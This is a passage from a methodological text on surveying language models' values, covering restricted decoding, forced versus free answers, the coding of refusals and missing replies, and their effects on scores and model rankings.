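The schema permits only an opening brace as the first token, so the brace gets a probability of 100% even if the model had put 95% on the first word of "As an AI, I have no opinion". The schema also forces the word "answer" and the punctuation around it. The model's own probabilities first affect the output after the quotation mark that opens the value.

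At each step $t$, the software keeps the set $V_t$ of tokens that can still lead to a permitted answer and rescales their probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_t} p(v \mid q, s_{<t})} \qquad \text{for } s_t \in V_t$$

All other tokens get zero. The software applies this rule one token at a time, without looking ahead to how the model would have finished. Say that after the quotation mark the model gives "Very" 10%, "Fairly" 30% and "Not" 60%, but nine times out of ten it would have continued "Not" with "applicable":

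| Answer | Without restriction | Permitted answers only, rescaled | Restricted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Fairly important | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| Not very important | 3% | 6.5% | 30% |
| Not at all important | 3% | 6.5% | 30% |
| Not applicable | 54% | left out | blocked |
| Mean score | none | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The third column shows what the researcher would get by generating many replies and dropping the ones that name no choice. Restricted decoding gives a different result because the software accepts "Not", which begins two of the choices, and blocks "applicable" only at the next step. All the probability of "not applicable" then goes to the two choices that play down the law, and the mean falls by 0.8 points.

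Using letters as the permitted answers largely avoids this, because the software blocks other replies at the step where the model picks a letter and divides their probability among the letters in proportion to the probability each already had. But the letter still follows an opening that the model might never have written, as it does after a prefix such as "My answer is". To see how much the restriction matters, the researcher can check the permitted tokens' total probability before rescaling, as with first-token readout, or run the same prompts once without the restriction and read the replies.

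### Eight ways to get a survey answer

*Survey Response Generation*, by Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, compares restricted decoding with the alternatives, using 32 million responses generated with eight methods and ten open models. The models come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and have between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Two are Qwen models with reasoning switched on.

Each response was the model's prediction of a real survey respondent's answer, based on a short profile of that person. Three of the four surveys asked about a vote: the 2016 American National Election Study, with 4,270 respondents, and the German Longitudinal Election Study of 2017 and 2025, with 1,976 and 6,771. From the fourth, a 2021 wave of Pew's American Trends Panel, the researchers took 500 respondents and seven questions about social and cultural change.

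They presented the answer options in four formats, as full text or with letters, and in the original or the reverse order. To measure whether a method gave the same answer in all four, they used Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters. Here the formats take the place of the raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the average share of format pairs that agree, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

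| Method | How it gets an answer | Kappa, 7–8B models | Kappa, 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reads the options' probabilities off the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model fills in a schema that accepts only the options | 0.49 | 0.74 |
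| Restricted reasoning | The same, after a free passage of reasoning | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | The model writes a probability for each option into a schema | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | The model answers freely, then assigns its text to an option | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | The model answers freely, then gives each option a probability | 0.45 | 0.69 |

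If two answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.27 would mean that two formats agreed on about 64% of the people, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean 87%. For the larger models, restricted choice was almost as consistent as free text and far more consistent than the first token's probabilities. Among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method scored above 0.34.

Restricted choice also predicted individual answers better than first-token probabilities did, especially on the German surveys, which had nine or ten options. Part of this advantage arises because the researchers counted an invalid response as a wrong prediction, and restricted choice hardly ever produces one. Asking the model to write out probabilities predicted the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, better than restricted choice did on three of the four surveys. Reasoning did not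 consistently improve the results, and free text took far more computing time.

The 0.76 for open text also involves a forced choice. The model answered freely, but a second prompt then had the same model classify its answers by restricted choice. The question in that prompt allows for a text with no single preference, but the schema lists only the options, so the model still has to classify an undecided text as a vote or an opinion.

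Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricted methods for simulating survey respondents. They do not claim that the results carry over to measuring the model itself, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The prompt instructs the model to act as a political scientist predicting someone's answer, so a reply that it has no opinions would be irrelevant. The profiles also contain strong clues. Given "a strong Democrat", a model will probably predict a vote for Clinton in every format, whereas nothing in the law prompt suggests an answer. Even a kappa of 1 would only mean that the model picks the same option whenever it has to pick, and would not show what it would do otherwise.

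### The argument against forced answers

Röttger and colleagues made the case against forced answers in their work on the Political Compass Test. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use chat models rarely give them a list of choices and insist on one.
2. A model's answers change when the researcher removes the force or the list.
3. Forced answers therefore don't show what users meet.

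They add an objection that doesn't depend on users. If a model takes no side by default, they argue, the side it picks when forced does not justify conclusions about the model.

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies, ten of which had used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the test's four options. One of these ten described the forced format as giving the model freedom to show its inherent biases. To test that idea, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models from 2023 all 62 propositions with the four options listed but no instruction to pick one. An answer was valid only if it chose exactly one option. Three of the four GPT models and the open model Zephyr gave no valid answers, and the remaining GPT model gave one. Llama2-7b-Chat gave a valid answer to 6.5% of the propositions and the 13B version to 45.2%. The highest rates were 75.8% and 71.0%, from the two versions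 of Mistral 7B.

They then added four wordings of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The second required the model to pick an option, the third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. More pressure did not reliably produce more answers. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any wording. The Llama 2 models followed the two plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned consequences, while Mistral 7B v0.1 gave 100% valid answers under all four. A study that uses one wording for all its models therefore puts a different amount of pressure on each.

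The researchers examined the content of the answers in two further experiments, with Mistral 7B v0.1 and a version of GPT-3.5. In one, they kept the instruction that forced a choice the same and worded the opening question in ten ways, for example "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but each moved further within it than the distance between where the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Mistral's answers were contradictory on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's on 23.

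In the other experiment, the models wrote a blog post, a podcast answer or another short text about each proposition. GPT-4 then classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, with 99 to 100% accuracy against human labels. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its written texts. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

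### Do users ever force a choice?

The first premise is reasonable for conversations. Röttger and colleagues base it on studies of real chat logs, in which people raise contested topics but rarely as a questionnaire.

Many calls to a language model now come from other software, though. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, note that large technology companies have announced the use of models in content moderation. A moderation program may need "keep" or "remove" for every post, and its developer can force the model to choose one with the same restricted decoding that a survey researcher uses. The forced answer is then what affects people, even though the model would write a balanced essay in a chat.

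This weakens the premise but doesn't justify using the Political Compass. A moderation system judges particular posts under a written policy, and its decisions could have little to do with whether the model picks "agree" for "All authority should be questioned". A forced survey resembles such a system only in format. A researcher interested in moderation would do better to force choices about posts.

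### Does the answer change without the force?

The experiments support the second premise's two claims to different degrees. Removing the instruction to choose changes what the models return, since most of them stop choosing. But the results for the different wordings only count valid answers, so they do not show that a model which freely chose "agree" would choose "disagree" when forced.

In the writing tasks, where the models changed sides, Röttger and colleagues still told them to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing" to keep the comparison fair. The experiment therefore tests the effect of format, with some pressure to choose on both sides of the comparison. All 42 reversals ran from agreement to disagreement, and 79% of the hand-labelled texts disagreed with their proposition. This suggests that the reversals may partly reflect a general habit of disagreeing in writing,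 or of agreeing with listed statements, on top of any change in the models' views on particular issues. Such a habit would also move the models across the compass, in a direction that depends on how the test's propositions are worded. Most of the changes were towards the economic right and towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, and mainly tested models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. For multiple choice, they read the answer from the first token's probabilities, after checking that the models did generate the labels. For the open-ended version, they asked for a paragraph of arguments about the question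 and had Llama 3 judge which answer the paragraph favoured. They measured how far apart the resulting distributions were.

They found large models relatively consistent between the two formats, across paraphrases and within topics, which they say departs from Röttger and colleagues' findings. On paraphrases and topics, the two measures they also tested in people, the models were at least as consistent as the human participants. However, the humans gave only yes-or-no answers, which exaggerates their inconsistency. Consistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3's answers to related questions hardly varied on women's rights but were almost as inconsistent as possible on euthanasia. A forced answer is therefore less likely to match the model's answers elsewhere when the topic is contested, and contested topics are usually the ones researchers care about.

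Model size may explain much of the disagreement, since Röttger and colleagues found their reversals in a 7B model and GPT-3.5. The tasks also differ, because a request for arguments doesn't ask for the model's opinion, so a good reply may set out both sides. Moore and colleagues mostly gave the judge two labels, "supports" and "opposes", so a balanced paragraph still counted for one side. This labelling could account for some of the agreement between the formats. When Moore and colleagues let models abstain, consistency changed little or improved slightly, which suggests that forcing a choice had not artificially raised it.

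Models were also somewhat less consistent within a topic when they wrote freely. Yi and a Japanese model from Stability AI were 27% and 57% more consistent in multiple choice, while Llama 2 was 20% less consistent. These percentages reflect how well a model's answers to related questions fit together in each format, so they can't be compared with the 19 and 23 reversals, which are questions on which the two formats gave opposite answers.

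### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with different questions. Samway and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them into seven other languages. In the Likert version, the model rated each action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). In the open-ended version, it wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale.

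How well the two versions agreed depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B showed a wide gap in all the languages tested, while two large Qwen models showed little. A small comparison on 20 scenarios set eleven models against four human annotators. None of the models differed significantly from the annotators on the Likert scale, but nine did in open-ended form, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the annotators did.

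On this evidence, a questionnaire could make a model look closer to human judgment than its writing is. But with so few scenarios and annotators, finding no significant difference on the Likert scale doesn't establish a match. The two versions also differ in scoring as well as format, because the researchers took the Likert ratings from token probabilities where they could and the open-ended ratings from a judge's reading. The judge was reasonably reliable at the level this comparison needs. On 100 replies, two human raters gave the same score only 56% of the time but were within one point of each other on 95%, and the judge was two or more points away from either of them on only four. Since the scale had a neutral point and two conditional answers, a missing middle option can't explain the gaps.

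Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 360 questions in multiple-choice, Likert and open-ended form. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Each describes a situation and asks about one of two people, and "undetermined" is always among the choices. It is the correct answer for half of the questions, whose text doesn't contain enough information.

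Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in open-ended form. This reversal was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for reasoning. The models took fewer stereotyped positions in free text largely because they took fewer positions of any kind. In one example, the text makes clear that a boy, not a girl, struggles with mathematics. Mistral correctly chose the boy from the list, but in free text it replied that the information did not directly show this. The benchmark counts that incorrect reply as unbiased.

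The multiple-choice version also offered "Undetermined", but the models chose it less often than they abstained in free text. Adding an option to abstain therefore does not reproduce the conditions of a free reply, so a "no opinion" box in a value survey does not remove the objection to forced choice.

The second part of the study measured how close the models' answers were to those of the American public on 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA. Mistral came closest of the three in the multiple-choice and open-ended formats and was furthest away in the Likert format, while Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that changing the format also changes the task. Their Likert version asks for a separate rating of each statement, so a model can agree with two answers that exclude each other in the original question. Part of the difference in the Likert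 results comes from how the researchers converted those ratings back into a distribution.

The least favorable result comes from a benchmark called STONIC, as cited in *GYROval*. STONIC compared models' answers to a questionnaire on ten basic values with the values in their free-text responses to described situations. The median rank correlation within the same model was 0.04, so the order of a model's values in the questionnaire was almost unrelated to their order in the free text. The questionnaire and the situations differ in content as well as format, so forced choice can account for only part of that gap.

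These results support a weaker version of the second premise than the one Röttger and colleagues gave. Answers can change with the format, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking of models, but some models on some topics give much the same answer either way. A researcher can't tell which case applies from the forced answers alone, and has to collect some free replies to the same questions.

### What a forced answer describes

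A forced answer shows what the model does when it has to choose one of these options under this wording. That conditional disposition is a real property of the model, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, so the separate objection that a forced answer shows nothing about the model goes too far. A moderation program or a user who insists on one word may bring the disposition out.

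How a model answers when forced to choose is a different property from how it replies when nobody demands a choice. Neither is more the model's own than the other. Röttger and colleagues observe that developers train chat models to have certain default positions and behaviours, and setting out both sides can be one of those defaults. The claim that forcing a choice reveals an opinion hidden beneath such a default needs separate evidence. If there is a hidden opinion, the forced answers should predict which way the model leans in its other writing. For GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, they failed to do so on about a third of the Political Compass propositions.

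A researcher could test this with the law question. Suppose that in 100 free replies, the model chooses "fairly important" in 20, chooses "not very important" in five and weighs up both sides in 75. When it does choose, it picks "fairly important" 80% of the time. If it also picks that answer in about 80 of 100 forced replies, the instruction to choose has probably just made it choose more often, without changing the balance between the answers. If it picks "not very important" in 70, the instruction has also changed that balance, and the forced result would mislead anyone who took it for a summary of the free replies.

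The condition also includes the exact wording. "Choose one of the options" and "or I will lose my job" are different conditions, so an answer that appears only under the threat supports a much narrower claim than one that stays the same under every wording. Röttger and colleagues found both kinds of answer. On some propositions, the models they tested kept the same position under every wording.

Some researchers accept the restriction and say so. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass because its fixed choices make large-scale comparison practical, and describes its results as positions on that test, not as unconstrained political reasoning. It also cites, as support, work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on several different tests. But Röttger and colleagues record that Rozado also told the models to choose, repeated a question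 up to ten times until he got a valid answer, and picked one at random if none came. Agreement between tests given this way suggests that the disposition models show when forced to choose is fairly general, but it isn't evidence about how they reply when they aren't forced.

*GYROval* likewise defends binary choices as a way to compare models. Its scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale with the role, topic or language, but the order of the 20 models remained largely the same. But these comparisons all used the same two-option format, and Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the order of their three models could reverse when the format changed. A stable ranking under forced choice therefore supports the claim that one model picks the law-abiding option more often than another when both have to pick. Free replies are needed to test whether it also defends the law more often in conversation.

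## Refusals, hedges and responses with no extractable answer

Free replies show how a chat model responds when it isn't forced to choose, but some contain no choice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* marks these replies as invalid and compares them to non-response in a survey of people. This is usually a small problem with people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, between 0.2% and 0.8% of human respondents' ratings were invalid, depending on the questionnaire. Chat models can produce far more invalid replies, and the cause can be a token limit or a badly written extractor rather than reluctance to answer.

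### Six kinds of reply

Suppose the question about obeying an unjust law has a fifth choice, "E. Refused". A reply can then end up without one of the four substantive answers in six ways:

| Kind of reply | Clear example |
|---|---|
| Offered option: the model picks "Refused" from the list | "E" |
| Refusal in text: the model declines to answer | "I don't take positions on questions like this." |
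| Hedge: the model discusses the question but settles on nothing | "It depends on the law and on who it harms." |
| Malformed output: the text expresses no position at all | "A B C D E A B C D" |
| Truncation: the token limit cuts the reply off before the answer | "There are several things to weigh. First," |
| Missed answer: the reply contains an answer, but the extractor finds none | "It matters a fair amount." |

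The last kind is the researcher's error, but in a dataset that records only letters and blanks it looks the same as the others. Neighbouring kinds also shade into each other, so the researcher needs a rule for borderline replies before the coding starts:

| Borderline between | Reply | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offered option and refusal in text | "I refuse to answer." | Count it as the option only if it gives the label or the exact wording |
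| Refusal in text and hedge | "I can't take a side, though B and C are both defensible." | Hedge, because it narrows the choice to two |
| Hedge and malformed output | "B/C" | Hedge if it names two choices, malformed if it lists them all |
| Malformed output and truncation | `{"answer": "Not` | Check the stop reason that the software returns with the reply |
| Truncation and missed answer | "Fairly important, because laws only work if most" | Record B, and note that the reply was cut off |

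The rule for "B/C" is the most arbitrary. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, base models tended to list several answer options, but they may just have been continuing the list in the prompt. A "B/C" response from a chat model could reflect real indecision.

The last two rows show why truncation works better as a separate note than as a category. Hung (2026) records it this way in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* because a reply can reach the token limit and still contain a readable answer. He also saved the stop reason with every response. Without the stop reason, nobody can tell afterwards whether the model or the token limit caused a broken reply.

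### Five treatments of the same 100 replies

Now suppose the researcher offers only "agree" and "disagree" for the statement that people should obey unjust laws, and collects 100 replies. The model agrees in 36, disagrees in 24 and refuses in 40. How strongly it appears to support obedience depends on what happens to the 40:

| Treatment | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 36 / 60 | 60% |
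| Count them as a category of their own | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Impute the most common answer | (36 + 40) / 100 | 76% |
| Re-ask with the same prompt until the model chooses | 36 / 60, on average | about 60% |
| Report bounds | from 36 / 100 to (36 + 40) / 100 | 36% to 76% |

All five start from the same data. What separates them is an assumption about $\pi$, the share of the 40 that would have been "agree" if the model had answered. Overall agreement $p$ is then

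$$p = 0.36 + 0.40\,\pi$$

Dropping the refusals sets $\pi$, the share of refusals that would have been agreement, to 0.6, which is the share of agreement among the replies that do answer. Imputing the most common answer sets it to 1. The bounds are wide because they allow $\pi$ to take any value from 0 to 1. Under the formula, however, agreement exceeds 50% only if $\pi$ is above 0.35, so a researcher who wants to report that the model mostly agrees has to argue that more than 35% of the refusals would have been agreement.

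Counting refusals as a category avoids the assumption because it measures something else, the share of all replies that agree. That share, 36%, describes what a user would see. It isn't comparable with a poll that reports only people who gave an answer, and it doesn't mean the other 64% disagree.

Imputation also makes the result look more precise than it is. With 60 answers, the standard error of the 60% is about 6.3 percentage points. Treating the imputed data as 100 real answers reduces the standard error of the 76% to about 4.3 points, although the researcher has learned nothing more about the model. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models to fill in answers missing from surveys of people, notes that statisticians judge imputation methods largely by whether they represent uncertainty accurately. Filling every gap with the same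 value fails this criterion because it understates the uncertainty.

Re-asking makes most sense for technical failures such as truncated replies. It does less to fix refusals. If the model samples each reply independently, repeating the prompt until it chooses an option gives the same 60% on average as dropping the refusals, but takes more queries. With greedy decoding, the model should refuse again. Answers produced by a more insistent prompt are forced answers and belong in a separate column.

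On a rating scale, the bounds come from giving every missing answer the lowest score, then the highest. If 60 replies to the four-point law question average 3 and 40 are missing, the overall mean lies between 2.2 (all missing answers score 1) and 3.4 (all score 4).

Researchers should treat truncated replies and refusals differently, because $\pi$ doesn't always describe anything real. It makes sense to ask which answer the model was heading for in a truncated reply, but a refusal may have no such answer, because declining can itself be the model's default. Suppose 25 of the 40 replies are refusals and 15 are truncated. The researcher can report a refusal rate of at least 25% and let only the truncated replies widen the range for agreement, which is then 36% to 51%.

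### When dropping is harmless

Dropping replies leaves the result unbiased if the missing answers would have been distributed like the observed ones. In the example, the error is

$$0.60 - p = 0.40\,(0.60 - \pi)$$

If half of the refusals would have been agreement, the true figure is 56%, and dropping the refusals overstates it by four points. If only a fifth would have been agreement, the true figure is 44%, and the reported majority for obedience is wrong.

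Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data, and *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) illustrates each by deleting answers from a survey of 189 people about preparing for disasters. Deleting 20% of the answers by chance makes them missing completely at random. Deleting more answers from low-income and minority respondents makes them missing at random, because the gaps depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Deleting more answers from people who were poorly prepared makes them missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the answers themselves.

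With chat models, a dropped network connection is a plausible case of the first pattern, and leaving those replies out does no harm. The second occurs when refusals depend on the prompt. Suppose the 100 replies came from two versions of the instruction, 50 from each:

| Version | Agree | Disagree | Refuse | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction | 33 | 12 | 5 | 73% |
| Strict instruction | 3 | 12 | 35 | 20% |
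| Both together | 36 | 24 | 40 | 60% |

The pooled 60% mostly reflects the mild version, which supplied three-quarters of the answers. If refusals are random within each version, the researcher can correct for this by calculating agreement for each version and averaging the results, which gives 47%.

The third pattern cannot be corrected in this way. A model might answer readily when it agrees with a statement but decline when its answer could offend. The missing answers would then be mostly disagreements, and nothing in the recorded data would show this.

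Dropping responses with no extractable answer is seldom harmless in value surveys, because models decline contested questions most often. A model may answer every question about helping others and refuse half of those about sexuality or religion. Its average over the answered questions then describes its least controversial positions. Even within one question, the replies that contain an answer may come from the wordings or samples in which the topic seemed less sensitive.

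### How often current models give no answer

Hung's study, an unreviewed preprint from a research sprint in August 2026, has the most detailed classification. It concerns the preferences of AI systems about their own situation, such as shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, so its rates may not carry over to questions about abortion or taxation. Hung put 15 such outcomes to eight models in five prompt formats, to find out how much of a measured preference depends on the format. He classified every response before scoring any. These are the shares in per cent:

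| Model | Valid | Refusal | Deflection or hedge | Malformed | Error | Reached token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
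| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 54.3 | 5.8 | 32.4 |

The treatment of invalid responses could hardly change a result for the first five models, but it could decide the result for the last two, Claude and Hermes, which need different remedies. Claude refused often, but refusals were only half of its invalid responses, so a study that counted every unreadable response as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 37% instead of 18%. Hermes, which Nous Research built on Llama 3.1, rarely refused. It mostly produced malformed text and reached the token limit in about a third of its responses.

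Hung tried to prevent such problems by screening each model with 50 trial prompts and admitting those that engaged with at least half. All eight passed. However, a screen for refusals is unlikely to catch a model that gives overlong responses, and a 50% threshold can still admit a model with many missing answers.

The question format also mattered, so a refusal rate from one questionnaire is a poor guide to the rate on another. When Hung asked at what rate a model would trade one outcome against another, 71.9% of responses across all models were valid and 8.6% were refusals. When he asked models to weigh points against a downside that grew in steps described in words, 92.3% were valid.

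Some of the valid responses may also have been refusals. On the exchange-rate questions, Claude answered zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini did so on 96%. A zero could mean that the model puts no value on the outcome or that it refuses to make such trades. Either way, the same answer to every question gives no ranking of preferences.

### How one model's refusals change the questionnaire for all

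Researchers who compare several models have to decide how to handle questions that only some of them answer. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, faced this problem when they gave ten commercial models 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey whose latest wave has 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. Three of the questions came in three wordings each, making 53 items. They asked each item 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

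The prompt asked for a whole number on the survey's scale but left the model free to write anything. Rules then mapped the replies to the scale. The researchers hand-checked 127 replies that were not just a single number and found that the rules had handled 97.6% of them correctly. Most of these replies were refusals or otherwise invalid, so the check mainly shows that the rules recognised non-answers, and is weaker evidence that they could extract an opinion from a paragraph.

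Between 0.8% and 20.8% of a model's replies were refusals. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues removed every item that at least one model had refused in all 20 attempts. This excluded eight items and left 45. They scored each model by how close its answers were to those of the respondents, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Refusal rate | Items answered at least once | Score on those items | Score on the 45 shared items |
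|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 52 | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |

Restricting the comparison to items that every model answered removed eight of the 53 items, seven of which Sonnet 4.5 never answered. DeepSeek V4 answered every item, yet its score fell by 0.024 because other models refused some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest refusal rate, but its score hardly moved, because a model already gets no credit for an item it refuses, so removing that item doesn't lower its score. The gap between Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 widened from 0.114 to 0.137, and GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to seventh, although no model changed an answer.

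Leaving all the items in doesn't solve the problem, because the models would then be scored on different items. DeepSeek would be scored on the most divisive topics, but Sonnet would not. Publishing scores with and without the excluded items, along with a list of those items, at least shows how much the exclusion changes the scores. To compare only two models, a researcher can use every item that both answered, regardless of a third model's refusals.

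Most of the excluded items concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, and the models tended to refuse the same ones. Four of the eight were also among the questions that people most often left unanswered. These included the two that people skipped most, which asked where respondents place themselves between left and right (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Excluding the left–right question removes one of the most informative items from a study of political values.

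The refusal rates on the 45 remaining items support the same reading. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4%, so nearly all its refusals had been on the excluded items. For Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning effort, the rate stayed at about 11%. This model's missing answers were spread across the questionnaire, which would fit a problem with the format better than reluctance about particular topics. Wightman and colleagues combine refusals and invalid answers in their breakdown by question, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

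The list of shared items depended partly on chance, since one valid answer in 20 attempts was enough to keep an item. When the researchers resampled the attempts, the number of shared items varied between 41 and 45. The models' scores also changed, but the differences between social groups, which were the subject of the study, remained stable. The researchers conclude that a model's exact score means little.

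Excluding incomplete cases can also discard much more data than was missing. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave a Llama model a personality questionnaire 15 times, and 37 of its 1,500 answers (2.5%) were refusals. The study did not impute answers to replace them. It calculated a trait score only if at least 14 of the trait's 16 items had valid answers, and it dropped the whole questionnaire if any trait fell short. Five of the 15 questionnaires were dropped because of refusals.

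Hung's analysis required a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repetition, but 158 of the 3,000 combinations (5.3%) had none. To get a complete table, he had to exclude Claude, Hermes and Llama, which removed 37.5% of the combinations, even though Llama was missing only about five of its 375 scores. He names the excluded models and states that his results hold only for the remaining five. This restriction matters because Claude's developer has made public commitments based on its models' stated preferences.

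### What 48 analysis variants can test

Repeating the analysis with a different treatment of missing answers is a good check, but it only covers the treatments the researcher tries. *GYROval*, the benchmark of two-option scenarios, excludes refusals and unreadable replies in its main analysis. An alternative analysis replaces them with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. Combining this choice with others, such as how to average the answers and whether to keep scenarios with fewer than five valid runs, gives 48 variants of the analysis.

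In the English version, 2,658 of 148,500 replies (1.79%) named neither option. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. Imputing the missing answers changed the agreement between model rankings under different conditions by at most 0.0051, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The 48 variants led to the same conclusions.

This is reassuring about occasional failures, but it shows little about scenarios that a model never answered, because they have no most common answer to fill in. Imputation replaced only 1,518 replies. The other 1,140 match the 30 runs in each of 38 cases where a model never gave a usable reply to a scenario. Those cases remained missing in both versions, and all were from four models. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite had 11 each, and gpt-oss-120b had five.

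Bounds on a model's result can account for unanswered scenarios. If a model leaves 11 of 225 scenarios unanswered, the share of answers on the counted side could be anywhere within a range of 4.9 percentage points. That could change the model's place among models with similar scores in the middle of the ranking, but it wouldn't move a model from the top to the bottom.

### Refusals that fall unevenly

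Missing answers matter most when a study compares groups and the model refuses questions about one group more often. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Refusal Is Not Scored* with a bias audit that asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. They collected 360 responses to questions about how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and another 360 to questions about what help the person should get. As in many audits, they filtered out the refusals before scoring.

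All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 and 33. The filter therefore removed a large difference in treatment before scoring. These figures don't show how common the problem is, because only one small model refused, and it may have done so because of sanctions rather than nationality.

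Putting the refusals back didn't help. The researchers ran them through seven scoring tools, including word lists and language models acting as judges. One word list, Bias-Lexicon, scored polite refusals as almost free of objectionable content. Without the refusals, its scores for responses about North Koreans were 2.16 times those for Americans. With them, the ratio fell to 1.95, so North Koreans looked less badly treated even though the model refused more often for them. Another list, HurtLex, showed a wider gap, but only because it contained the word "can", which the software matched in "I can't".

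Scoring a refusal as the neutral midpoint in a value survey is a mistake. If a model gives strong answers about one religion and refuses to discuss another, this scoring will make it appear moderate about the second.

Errors in detecting refusals can also be uneven across groups. The filter searched for phrases such as "I can't", and an early version missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, because the model's output used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Missing them would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. In the first set, the filter wrongly flagged four full answers that contained one of the phrases, and these were also all about North Koreans.

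Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the score of the responses that do answer. They also recommend a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI but then answer. In the first set, 28 of the 160 scored responses about Americans did this, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans, the reverse of the pattern for refusals. Counting these replies as refusals would have made the two groups' refusal rates look more alike and discarded 36 responses that contained an answer.

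## Decoding, repeated sampling and the choice of score

Besides deciding how to treat missing answers, researchers choose how the model generates its answers and which formula turns the remaining ones into a score. Either choice can change which country the model seems to resemble.

### One answer, many answers or probabilities

Suppose a model uses a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to rate the statement that people should obey unjust laws. It gives 1 a probability of 40%, and 4 and 5 a probability of 30% each. Greedy decoding returns 1 every time, so the model seems to disagree strongly. Under sampling, 60% of its replies would agree with the statement, and the mean rating would be 3.1.

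If the model replies with only a number, the greedy answer is the mode of this distribution. If it reasons first, the greedy answer may not be the mode, because its one chain of reasoning may end in an answer that is rare among sampled replies.

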